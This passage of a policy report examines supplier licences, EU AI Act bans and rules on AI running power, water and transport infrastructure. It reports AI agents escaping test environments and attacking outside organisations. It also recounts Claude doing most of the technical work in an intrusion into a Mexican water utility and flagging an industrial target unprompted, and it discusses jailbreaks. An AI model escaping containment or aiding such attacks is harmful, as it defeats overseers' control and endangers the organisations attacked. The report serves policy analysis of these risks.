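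The Pentagon could replace Claude, though not quickly. According to Constantin, its chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic, and expected the rest to follow by the end of that month. Anthropic's ban kept its own models out of future surveillance and weapons work, but outsiders can't tell whether it reduced either activity because they can't see what the replacements do.

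The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European supplier that refused a military use would also have only its contract to rely on.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's Llama models are open-weight. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes their licence as commercially permissive, with an acceptable use policy attached. That policy forbids using Llama for military purposes, warfare, espionage or the nuclear industry, or to operate critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. As written, it is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which allows control of dangerous machinery under certain conditions.

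On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team adapted the model for gathering intelligence and answering questions on military subjects. In their paper, published that June, they wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether the PLA was using the tool.

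Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also called a single outdated model irrelevant to a country investing so heavily in AI. Meta may have been right about ChatBIT, because the researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, very few by the field's standards. A Meta research executive questioned how much they could have achieved with so little data.

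The case is more troubling as evidence about detection. The public learned of the breach because the researchers described it in a paper, with their names and institutions. A group that wanted to keep its work secret would have left out those details, and Meta would have had no logs to search. Even with the names, Meta could do little. Its licence requires anyone who breaks the terms to delete the model, but Meta can't make a military institute in Beijing do so.

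Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for defence and national security. Its partners included Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the permission to several allied countries. The exception brought the ban on a purpose closer to a ban on certain users, since the Pentagon could now use Llama for the kind of intelligence analysis forbidden to the PLA.

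Meta's change of terms also shows that the original ban had restrained American defence contractors, who have lawyers who read licences and do business where Meta can sue them. They could not openly build on Llama until the terms changed, while the Chinese researchers had gone ahead without permission.

### What other open-weight licences forbid

Many developers of strong open-weight models have stopped trying to control how people use them. The Chinese company DeepSeek prohibited military use in the licence for its V3 model of December 2024. A month later, it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard licence that does not restrict what the model is used for. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, another standard licence without use bans. Moonshot released Kimi K2 that July under the MIT licence, adding only a requirement that very large commercial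 products display the model's name.

OpenAI restricts its hosted models more than its open-weight ones. Its policy for hosted models forbids weapons work and requires human review in a dozen areas. It released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a very brief usage policy that asks people to obey the law. This is at least realistic, since a long list of prohibitions would have been nearly impossible to police.

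Other developers have tried to make use bans apply to everyone who later receives the model. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people copy and modify a model but list forbidden purposes. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. An international group of researchers released BLOOM, a large language model, under such a licence in 2022. Its forbidden purposes included two high-stakes uses, giving medical advice and interpreting medical results.

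Licence bans are weakest when a model is passed on, because the restrictions can be dropped along the way, a problem researchers call licence drift. For example, a developer might download a model whose licence forbids medical use, adapt it to write better summaries and upload the new version labelled "MIT". A programmer then builds that version into an app and publishes the code under the same label. A hospital that adopts the app sees a licence with no restrictions and has no reason to suspect there was ever a medical ban.

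Developers often drop a model's licence restrictions when they build applications with it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from datasets and models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, to the open-source applications that use them on GitHub. It covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers removed restrictive clauses by choosing more permissive terms.

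That figure doesn't mean that a third of applications use a model in a forbidden way. The restrictive clauses may not concern high-stakes uses, and most apps that drop a ban on military use are presumably not military. The original terms may also still bind the next user despite a wrong label. But a user who has never seen those terms can't knowingly follow them, so drift weakens the ban among the law-abiding people it was most likely to influence. The study covers only public code, and the rate may be higher or lower in the private software of companies or armies.

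Licences also change earlier in the chain, when developers build one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of parent and child models on Hugging Face, which had 162 kinds of licence. The changes were mostly from commercial licences with custom terms to permissive or copyleft ones. (Copyleft licences require people to share their modified versions on the same terms.) Gemma, Google's open-weight family, has a licence that restricts certain uses, but developers who changed it most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such limits. The study interprets this as a sign that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of being sued.

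Some of this is probably carelessness, which software can help with. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that checks almost 200 kinds of licence clause for conflicts, and report that it can resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in software applications. A site like Hugging Face could run a similar check when someone uploads a model, which would help an honest developer who chose the wrong licence label by mistake.

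The supplier of an ordinary hosted model is in a much stronger position because it can cut off a customer the same day without going to court, though a customer with money can usually find another supplier. Even Anthropic, which couldn't switch off the copies the Pentagon already had, could refuse to provide new ones on the Pentagon's terms, and replacing Claude took the Pentagon months. The Chinese researchers didn't need a replacement because they already had Llama. Meta could only sue, and for that it would need a defendant it could identify and a court whose orders that defendant would obey.

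## The EU's list of banned practices and the problem of defining high-stakes

Unlike a supplier ban, a statutory ban binds every company on the market, whatever its contracts allow. But the legislature has to define the banned uses precisely enough that companies can obey the law and courts can apply it. The European Union tried to do this in its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

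### How the Act sorts uses

The Act has four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain. Article 5 bans a short list of practices that the legislators considered unacceptable. At the next level, companies may sell and use high-risk systems if they meet duties such as managing risks, controlling data quality and arranging human oversight. Makers of chatbots and deepfake tools mostly just have to disclose that AI is involved. The Act does not regulate most other uses.

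A system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that it is a product already regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, as with AI in medical devices. The second is that its supplier intends it for one of the uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes.

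Annex III names particular uses within each of these areas, so a system isn't high-risk just because it is used in one of them. For example, the list includes AI that assesses risk for life or health insurance, but not for car insurance.

Article 5 originally contained eight bans:

| Article 5(1) | Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Applies only if they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm |
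| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same test as (a) |
| (c) | Social scoring from people's behaviour or personal traits | Applies only if bad treatment follows in an unrelated context or is out of proportion |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Building face recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping | Allows targeted searches for particular people |
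| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allows medical and safety uses |
| (g) | Inferring race, beliefs, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data | Allows labelling of lawfully acquired datasets |
| (h) | Live biometric identification by police in public places | Allows searches for certain victims, threats and suspects |

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

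In its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis*, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, says the bans cover specific situations in which someone puts an otherwise lawful system to a forbidden use. Whether a system is legal therefore depends on details of its use, as it does under the bans on emotion recognition and live identification.

### Emotion recognition at work

The legislators banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools for two reasons. They doubted the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also thought workers and students were in a weak position to object.

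For example, a call centre may not use software to detect anger in its agents' voices. It may use the same software on customers, perhaps to help agents cope with difficult calls. It may even use it on agents for training, provided that the results aren't shared with the people who decide on promotions and don't affect anyone's job in any other way.

The ban on emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, which the European Commission interprets broadly enough to include posture and the way someone types. Article 5 therefore bars an employer from using AI to detect frustration in how hard an employee hits the keys, but not in what the employee writes.

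Observing a face or body doesn't always involve inferring emotion. A broadcaster may use AI to count how often its presenters smile, but not to infer that they are happy. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so a system may warn a tired pilot to take a break.

The exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer can't use the medical exception to monitor general stress levels or burnout. It may measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, where a lapse of concentration could injure people, but it may not use the data to judge that person's performance.

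Most of these distinctions follow from the reasons for the ban. A customer can hang up, but an agent who needs the job can't easily leave. The exclusion of text is harder to justify, because employees depend on their boss just as much when the boss reads their moods from chat messages.

The supplier often can't tell whether its software is listening to agents or customers. The Commission accepts this and expects suppliers to forbid the illegal use in their terms, give buyers proper instructions and act if they learn of misuse. It doesn't want them to monitor buyers generally. The statutory ban therefore relies partly on suppliers' own bans, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section, although an authority can also act against the employer directly.

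### Live identification by police

Police may not use remote biometric identification in real time in publicly accessible places unless an exception applies. These systems recognise people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces, voices or gait with a database. The ban applies only to use, so companies may still make and sell the systems.

In the Commission's examples, whether the ban applies depends on who the identification is for, and when and where it happens. A shopping mall may use live face recognition to find shoplifters for itself without falling under the ban, but it breaks the ban if it does so on behalf of the police at their request. Scanning concert visitors as they arrive counts as live identification, but searching the recordings after an incident doesn't. A street leading to a border crossing is normally a public place, while the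 crossing itself isn't.

There are three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The police can use these exceptions only if the country has passed a law that permits such use, and they normally need advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system.

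Police in a country with such a law could search for a kidnapped child within a defined area and period. They couldn't search for a burglar in the same way, because ordinary burglary isn't on the list of crimes. Nor could they scan football fans against a general watchlist, although some of the people on it might qualify for an individual search.

The distinction between live and later identification is less convincing. In one of the Commission's examples, police compare street camera recordings with photographs on social media to identify the organiser of a protest that nobody had announced to the authorities. Article 5 allows this because the identification isn't live, though the Act classifies it as high-risk. One purpose of the ban is to keep people from being afraid to demonstrate, and a protester has little reason to care whether the police identify them during the march or the next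 day. The Commission doubts that such a search would meet the separate requirement of strict necessity in data protection law.

### Why "high-stakes" is hard to define

Legislators listed practices in Article 5 and Annex III instead of writing a general definition of high-stakes use, but they still needed a test for what belongs on the lists. For Annex III, the test includes the severity of the possible harm and its probability. Often one is high and the other is low. A system that sets drug doses might rarely make a mistake but kill someone when it does, while one that screens benefit claims might often be wrong by small amounts.

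Defining high-stakes also means considering whether anyone can reverse the harm and how much control a person has over the decision. Both are matters of degree. A wrongly refused claimant can appeal and receive the money later, but this doesn't help much if they have already lost their home. A nurse who reads the notes before approving a recommendation has much more control than one who approves 400 recommendations in a shift.

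The stakes can vary within a single sector. Law enforcement, for example, uses cameras both to detect traffic offences and to identify murder suspects. In its 2026 review of the lists, the Commission decided that the traffic cameras were less risky than the uses already in Annex III, mainly because they typically lead to administrative penalties.

General-purpose models make classification even harder, because hospital staff could use the same model to write a colleague's leaving card and to suggest a drug dose.

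### Four definitions and one hospital chatbot

A rule could define high-stakes use by sector, by decision, by outcome or by named practice. Suppose a hospital has a chatbot that books appointments. It also asks patients about their symptoms and sorts them by urgency, so that some come in today and others wait a month. The table applies four invented rules to this chatbot.

| Definition | Example of a rule | Booking | Sorting by urgency |
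|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | No AI in healthcare | Banned | Banned |
| Decision | AI may not decide how soon a patient is seen | Probably allowed | Banned, unless a person decides |
| Outcome | No AI where an error could kill or seriously injure | Unclear | Banned |
| Named practice | AI may not assign urgency levels from patients' symptoms | Allowed | Banned |

The sector rule is the easiest to apply, but it needlessly bans the booking service and misses activities outside the sector that it would ban inside it. The maker of a wellbeing app that tells people whether their chest pain can wait might claim that the app isn't healthcare. The same problem arises with self-help chatbots that offer emotional support. Their makers often present them as wellbeing tools rather than medical devices, and the Commission found that most of those that aren't medical devices don't fit any use in Annex III.

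A rule about decisions comes closer to what matters, but the hospital can say that the chatbot only recommends and a nurse decides. This may be true, or the nurse may accept every recommendation. Article 5's ban on predicting crime has the same weakness. It covers predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality and exempts systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts. A rule about decisions can also cover more than intended. If a patient mentions chest pain while booking and the chatbot offers the next free slot, in three weeks, it has in effect decided how long that patient waits.

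The outcome rule addresses the real concern, and the report's opening definition of high-stakes use takes the same approach. But such a rule is hard to obey. A lost booking could delay a cancer diagnosis and kill someone, so a strict reading forbids the booking service too. A looser reading needs a probability threshold, and the hospital may not know how likely the harm is until it has used the system for years. The Act's own bans on manipulation require significant harm. The Commission thinks they may cover AI tools for scams, but only if the financial harm is significant and plausibly linked to the AI.

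Naming the practice gives the hospital the clearest instruction and doesn't restrict the booking service, but it misses close substitutes. The supplier could have the chatbot predict how long each consultation will take and put the long ones first, which might produce nearly the same queue without assigning anyone an urgency level. Someone would then have to notice the substitute and amend the list.

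The named practice seems the best of the four for a ban. Banning a harmless use by mistake destroys all its value, whereas imposing safety duties on it by mistake adds some expense and paperwork. It therefore makes sense to keep the list of bans narrow and the list of duties broader, as the AI Act roughly does.

The Act itself bans neither of the chatbot's functions, but it requires that the hospital's patients be able to tell they are dealing with AI. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage, so the urgency function is high-risk if it serves the emergency department. Whether it is high-risk for ordinary appointments is less clear and may depend on whether the software counts as a medical device.

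### The Commission's 2026 review

Each year the Commission has to assess whether to change the lists of banned practices in Article 5 and high-risk uses in Annex III. Unlike Article 5, which only new legislation can change, the Commission can add to Annex III on its own, as long as the new uses fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. When it considers whether a new ban is needed, the Commission looks for a practice that undermines fundamental rights or EU values, is missing from Article 5 and isn't adequately covered by other EU law.

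The European Commission published the first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May. The Commission asked the member states for their views, received 547 replies to a summer 2025 consultation, and examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. The incidents came from a database that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles mostly from news reports.

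Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or were already covered by other EU law, such as data protection and copyright law. About 30% deserved a closer look, and roughly two thirds of those involved a practice that is banned or might deserve a ban.

The one potential gap the Commission identified in Article 5 was AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The existing bans on manipulation didn't cover it because these tools don't manipulate their victims into doing anything. The Commission proposed no other changes, but it will keep monitoring several uses, including AI companions, debt collection, addictive design and systems that help keep infrastructure running.

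One member state suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop malware that could harm critical infrastructure. Existing law already criminalises such attacks, and this seemed sufficient to the Commission. As with the saboteur in the first section, a further ban would probably deter few attackers.

Slightly more than 10% of respondents wanted more bans, and around 20% wanted changes to Annex III. The Commission counted everyone who left those questions blank as satisfied with the existing lists, but some of them may have had no opinion, so it may have overstated support for the lists.

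The European Commission admits most of the review's other limits. Its incident data are incomplete, often come from outside Europe and consist of short summaries, so it reports many results only as "a substantial part" or "a small part". Nobody had yet enforced the bans, and the duties for high-risk systems hadn't taken effect. Many member states thought it was too early to change anything. The incident data were also a year old when the review appeared, which is a long time in AI. The review is useful for finding obvious omissions, but it can't show whether the bans work.

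### Enforcement so far

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published its guidelines, which don't bind the courts. Versions in all the EU's official languages did not appear until 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

The guidelines gave 2 August 2025 as the date from which penalties would apply, but the 2026 review gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on enforcing the bans. Companies therefore had to obey the bans for 18 months before the authorities had their full powers. People affected by a banned practice could already ask a national court for an injunction.

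The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover (Pingen, *eucrim*, 2025). For suppliers of general-purpose models that break the separate duties that apply to them, it is €15 million or 3%, according to the law firm WSGR.

Several bodies enforce the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose supplier also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most other systems. The AI Office would therefore investigate ChatGPT if it were suspected of manipulating its users, but a national authority would investigate a call centre suspected of monitoring its agents with another company's software.

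Supervision of the bans may be split among several authorities even within one country. In Denmark, the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises five of the eight original bans, the data protection authority supervises two, and the courts' administration also has a role.

In May 2026 member states were still naming their authorities. When enforcement began in August, the Commission was still reminding them to do so and to provide adequate resources. The Commission's own resources are modest too, with 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

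In September 2026, Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had completed its first inspections under Article 5 (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). An inspection isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. As of early December 2026, no official source appears to record a fine or formal infringement decision under Article 5, though a national authority could have opened a case without announcing it.

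The AI Office's first formal cases will probably test the Act's rules for general-purpose models rather than its list of bans. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), the office is preparing to act against OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) had already described the incidents in October as the first test of enforcement. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

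Some websites describe enforcement that can't have happened. *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (2026), a Praesum.ai article, reports that the Commission imposed fines of €18.4 million on 14 February 2026 for missing paperwork on high-risk systems. At that time, the Commission's enforcement powers hadn't started, and the duties the companies supposedly broke didn't yet apply.

Some firms may be breaking the rules even though none has been fined. Scott (2026) complained in *EU AI Act Shock*, an opinion piece published in the trade press in April, that vendors were still selling software that reads call-centre agents' emotions from their voices. The piece is weak evidence of how common the practice is, but the claim is plausible because a vendor can lawfully sell much the same product for use on customers, and an authority would have to look inside the call centre to see whose voices it analyses.

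### What happens just outside the ban

Some experts in the survey feared that banning certain uses would lead to laxer standards for closely related uses. The AI Act addresses this in principle, because most systems that fall under an exception to a ban are high-risk and must meet safety duties. These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028.

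As a result, uses just outside the ban face much lighter rules than those inside it. A supermarket that uses AI to read its cashiers' emotions risks a fine of up to 7% of turnover. If it reads its customers' emotions, it has had to inform them since August 2026, as WSGR points out, but it doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk duties for another year.

The legislators postponed duties that had never applied, so the supermarket is no freer than it was before the Act. This isn't quite the same as a ban lowering standards. Nobody has measured whether companies have moved into uses close to the banned ones or become more careless with them.

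Other laws also apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that a system outside Article 5 may still be illegal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. For example, the Dutch data protection authority told a supermarket that it couldn't use live face recognition against shoplifters, a private use that Article 5 doesn't ban.

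Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, made a plug-in that inferred employees' stress from their Slack and Microsoft Teams messages. Because the plug-in analysed text, it seems to fall just outside the Commission's interpretation of the ban on emotion recognition at work. Italy's data protection authority still issued a formal warning in May 2026, citing both the GDPR and the AI Act (PPC Land, 2026), but didn't impose a fine.

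The worry applies more strongly to the legislators. In the 2026 review, several respondents asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration, where the people affected are at least as vulnerable as employees. The European Commission saw no immediate need for one because it had no evidence that classifying these systems as high-risk was not enough to protect people's rights. But the duties for high-risk systems had never been in force, so nobody could have gathered such evidence. Two months later, the start of those duties was postponed to December 2027. Until then, migrants will be protected by neither a ban nor the duties that the Commission had treated as the alternative.

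## AI in control of power, water and transport

The duties for high-risk AI that legislators postponed to December 2027 also cover some of the AI in power grids, waterworks and traffic control. A city could lose its water because the utility's own AI made a mistake, or because an attacker used AI to break into the utility's systems. A ban on letting AI run the pumps could prevent the mistake but would do little to stop the attacker.

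### How an AI controller could empty a water tower

Waterworks, power stations and traffic lights run on operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. In a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the water level in a tank, and a controller compares the reading with its instructions and switches a pump on or off. Staff in a control room watch many controllers on screens and can take over.

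Dangerous equipment usually also has safety functions that bring it to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. For example, the relief valve on a boiler opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller is doing. A good safety function has its own sensor and wiring, so a single fault can't disable both the controller and the protection.

Suppose a machine-learning controller decides when to refill a town's water tower. It has learned how much water the town uses at each hour, and it saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap. One day the level sensor starts to read 3 metres too high. (The numbers are invented.)

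1. At 6 p.m. the tower holds 3 metres of water, but the sensor reports 6.
2. The level is falling by a metre an hour. The controller calculates that 2 metres will be left at 10 p.m., when electricity gets cheaper, so it leaves the pumps off.
3. By 9 p.m. the tower is empty, and the taps and fire hydrants run dry.

A float switch set at 1.5 metres would have started the pumps at 7.30 p.m. regardless of the controller's output. But the company may have removed the switch to save on maintenance. Or it may have let the AI screen alarms, which could then dismiss the switch's signal as false because it contradicts the level sensor.

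An old-fashioned controller would have relied on the faulty sensor too. One that starts the pumps when the reading drops to 4 metres would have started them at 8 p.m., with only a metre of water left. A conventional program that schedules pumping around electricity prices could have made the same mistake as the AI. A better AI might even have prevented the problem by checking the sensor reading against the flow into and out of the tower and detecting the error.

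Other problems are more specific to AI. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency for infrastructure, lists several in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies. One is drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because conditions have changed since its training. A new housing estate, for instance, might push the town's evening demand above anything in the controller's training data. Engineers may also struggle to find out why a model made a decision, which makes errors slower to fix. Staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment by hand, which they would need to do if the AI failed.

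### What the existing approaches forbid

Besides CISA's guidance, three other texts address AI run by operators. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which infrastructure systems are high-risk under the AI Act. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) sets a condition for AI that controls infrastructure. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records what 76 experts discussed at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025. None of the four texts contains a ban in force.

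| | Legal force | Forbids | Requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties from December 2027 | Nothing specific to infrastructure | Requires safety duties for AI used as a safety component |
| CISA | Voluntary | Nothing | Advises against letting language models make safety decisions |
| Montana's Act | Binding | No use of AI by operators | Requires a risk management policy once the AI is in use |
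| The Future Society | None | Nothing | Reports support for a ban on AI acting without a person |

The European Commission limits the high-risk category for infrastructure to AI that directly protects people or property from physical harm, such as systems that monitor water pressure or look for anomalies in the grid to help staff decide whether a shutdown is needed. AI that forecasts electricity demand doesn't count, because separate systems handle safety. The rules apply only to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. They exclude the safety systems of nuclear reactors, which come under separate nuclear law.

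The European Commission's draft, published on 19 May 2026, excludes AI that only optimises cost or performance from the high-risk rules. The rules might therefore not cover the AI that emptied the water tower, because its purpose is to save money. The draft also takes into account whether an independent backup, such as the float switch, could prevent the harm, which gives operators a reason to keep their backups. But a controller not designed as a safety component can still do serious damage when there is no backup. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December.

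CISA is more cautious about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because they can make up plausible but false information. It writes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure they can go back to conventional automation or manual control. It prefers that AI receive data sent out of the control network rather than have permanent access to that network. This advice is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule.

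The bill first put before the Montana Legislature was much stricter than the version that passed. It required operators to be able to switch off an AI system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Operators would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without AI and review it every year. These conditions fell short of a ban, but they would have dealt with the most dangerous kind of dependence on AI.

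The final Act requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes a recognised standard into account. The operator has to write it after putting the AI into service, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act sets no penalty for failing to write one. It covers AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", a term it doesn't define.

The Act also makes a future ban harder to adopt. State and local bodies in Montana may restrict the lawful private use of computing only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down infrastructure AI as one such interest, but the final Act lists the risk management policy instead. The list is open-ended, so a regulator could still argue for a shutdown rule, but it would have to show that nothing less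 restrictive would work.

The London participants went furthest, discussing a rule under which AI "can recommend actions but can never execute them without human intervention", and limits or prohibitions on autonomous control in energy, water and finance. Their main argument was that no safeguard can block every jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its safeguards, because there are almost endless ways to write one. A jailbroken model in charge of a power grid would put the grid at risk. The Future Society reports that these ideas had notable support but not full consensus.

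Taken literally, the London rule would forbid some useful emergency protection. For example, equipment has to disconnect a short-circuited power line in a fraction of a second, before anyone could read and approve an AI's recommendation. A person can approve less urgent decisions, such as a pumping schedule, in advance.

### California's attempts

No US state appears to have adopted a binding ban on AI control of infrastructure in 2026. California considered a bill close to one, SB 833. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required a person to approve any action by AI in infrastructure run by state agencies before the AI carried it out. Overseers could have waived this requirement if prior approval would substantially disrupt the system's operation. The exception would have solved the problem of the short-circuited power line, but an agency could also have used it whenever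 approval was inconvenient. The bill stalled in committee in August 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025).

Its sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, also introduced SB 1011, a bill about power and gas utilities. The bill would have required human involvement in high-risk decisions made with AI, according to DiFeliciantonio's *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (2026). Three Senate committees approved it by 13 votes to 3, 7 to 2 and 5 to 2, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1011* (2026). McNerney then had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) lists no reason for the move.

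The Ohio Legislature has considered a bill that, like Montana's law, limits government restrictions on computing and has a clause on AI-controlled infrastructure. A similar New Hampshire bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

### Why a ban on operators could work

A regulator could enforce a ban on AI control of infrastructure more easily than most of the bans described so far, because there are far fewer utilities than chatbot users and the authorities know which companies they are. In California, for example, the Public Utilities Commission regulates private power and gas companies, while governing boards oversee public ones, as Legilist's *SB 1011* (2026) explains. EU member states already have to identify their critical operators. Meta's licence for Llama forbids using the model to operate critical infrastructure, but Meta can't inspect facilities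 to check that operators comply.

A ban would also push little of this use abroad, because a water company can't move its reservoir to a country with looser rules. A fine or a lost licence could easily cost the company more than it saves by using AI.

Inspectors could also check operators' records. CISA advises operators to keep an inventory of their AI components, log the components' inputs and outputs, and record the AI's actions separately from those of staff. A regulator could make these records compulsory and compare them with the equipment on site.

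Some breaches would still be hard to find. Manufacturers now sell control devices with AI built in, so a utility could break a ban without knowing it. CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and to let the operator turn them off. An engineer who uses a private phone to ask a chatbot for advice leaves no trace in the control system.

The biggest loophole is human approval, which can become a formality in a control room as easily as in a hospital. An inspector could check the log for suspicious patterns, such as approvals given within a second or no refusals in a year, but operators would also rarely refuse an AI that is usually right.

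### The trouble with banning AI from the control room

Automation has run infrastructure for decades, and a ban would have to distinguish AI from other automation. CISA says operators have used machine learning and statistical models for many years. Its broad classification of AI also includes the fixed logic that switches equipment on and off, and some conventional safety systems. A ban that used this definition would prohibit controls that waterworks need to run.

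A ban could cover only machine learning, as Montana's definition does. This would be more workable, but it wouldn't match the danger very well. It could forbid a small trained model that stops an overheating motor and still allow the hand-written scheduling program that empties the water tower.

The EU regulates high-risk AI systems rather than banning them, but it still has trouble separating them from the rest. The European Commission treats AI that detects worn parts as a safety component if a missed repair could directly endanger people. Yet its examples exclude AI that predicts maintenance needs for roads and gas pipelines, because other safeguards work independently of it. Two engineers could reasonably disagree about how to classify such a system on the same pipeline, and under a ban the wrong classification would make the operator lose the whole system.

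AI can also make infrastructure safer. The Commission's examples of safety components include a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and one that predicts sewage overflows that could affect drinking water. A ban that removed these systems would leave bridges and water supplies less protected.

The evidence that AI makes infrastructure cheaper to run is weaker. CISA mentions lower costs and greater efficiency as possible benefits but doesn't measure them. It describes a fictional operator whose targets for AI are to cut a generator's downtime by 25% and its maintenance costs by 15%. The London participants expected some governments to resist strict limits because slow adoption could be expensive for their economies. They may be right that governments would resist, but The Future Society doesn't estimate the expense.

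These objections are much weaker against a rule that only forbids operators to rely on a machine-learning model as the *sole* safeguard against serious physical harm than they are against a general ban on AI control, where they are strong. The water company could keep its AI controller as long as the float switch worked without it. The bridge operator could keep the warning system alongside ordinary weight limits. An inspector could check the water company's compliance by disconnecting the AI, lowering the float and seeing whether the pumps start.

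Under such a rule, operators would lose the savings they expected from removing older equipment but keep most of the benefits of AI. The rule would also avoid most arguments about whether an optimisation program counts as AI, because inspectors would test the backup, not the program. Montana's original bill came close to this by requiring a tested fallback.

### An attack on a Mexican water utility

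None of these rules would have stopped whoever broke into the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the intrusion, which was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials, and Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, analysed more than 350 items from them, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

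The attacker used two commercial AI services: Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. Once inside the utility's office network, Claude found a system connected with the industrial equipment and flagged it as a valuable target, though the attacker had not set out to find one. Claude then tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems.

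The attack used known techniques, but AI made them quicker and easier to apply. Developing tools took hours instead of the usual days or weeks. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control, and Claude supplied it. Dragos thinks some public fears about AI taking down infrastructure by itself are exaggerated, because it hasn't seen attackers use AI this way. However, its evidence comes from early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since then.

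A law against using AI for such attacks would add little, because breaking into a utility's computers is generally a crime already. An extra charge also wouldn't help to find the attacker, whom nobody has publicly identified.

A separate offence could have some value if it let the police act while someone was still using AI to prepare a break-in. But security staff also look for weaknesses, so the police would have to prove an intention to attack. If they can prove that, existing laws on attempted crimes or conspiracy may already be enough.

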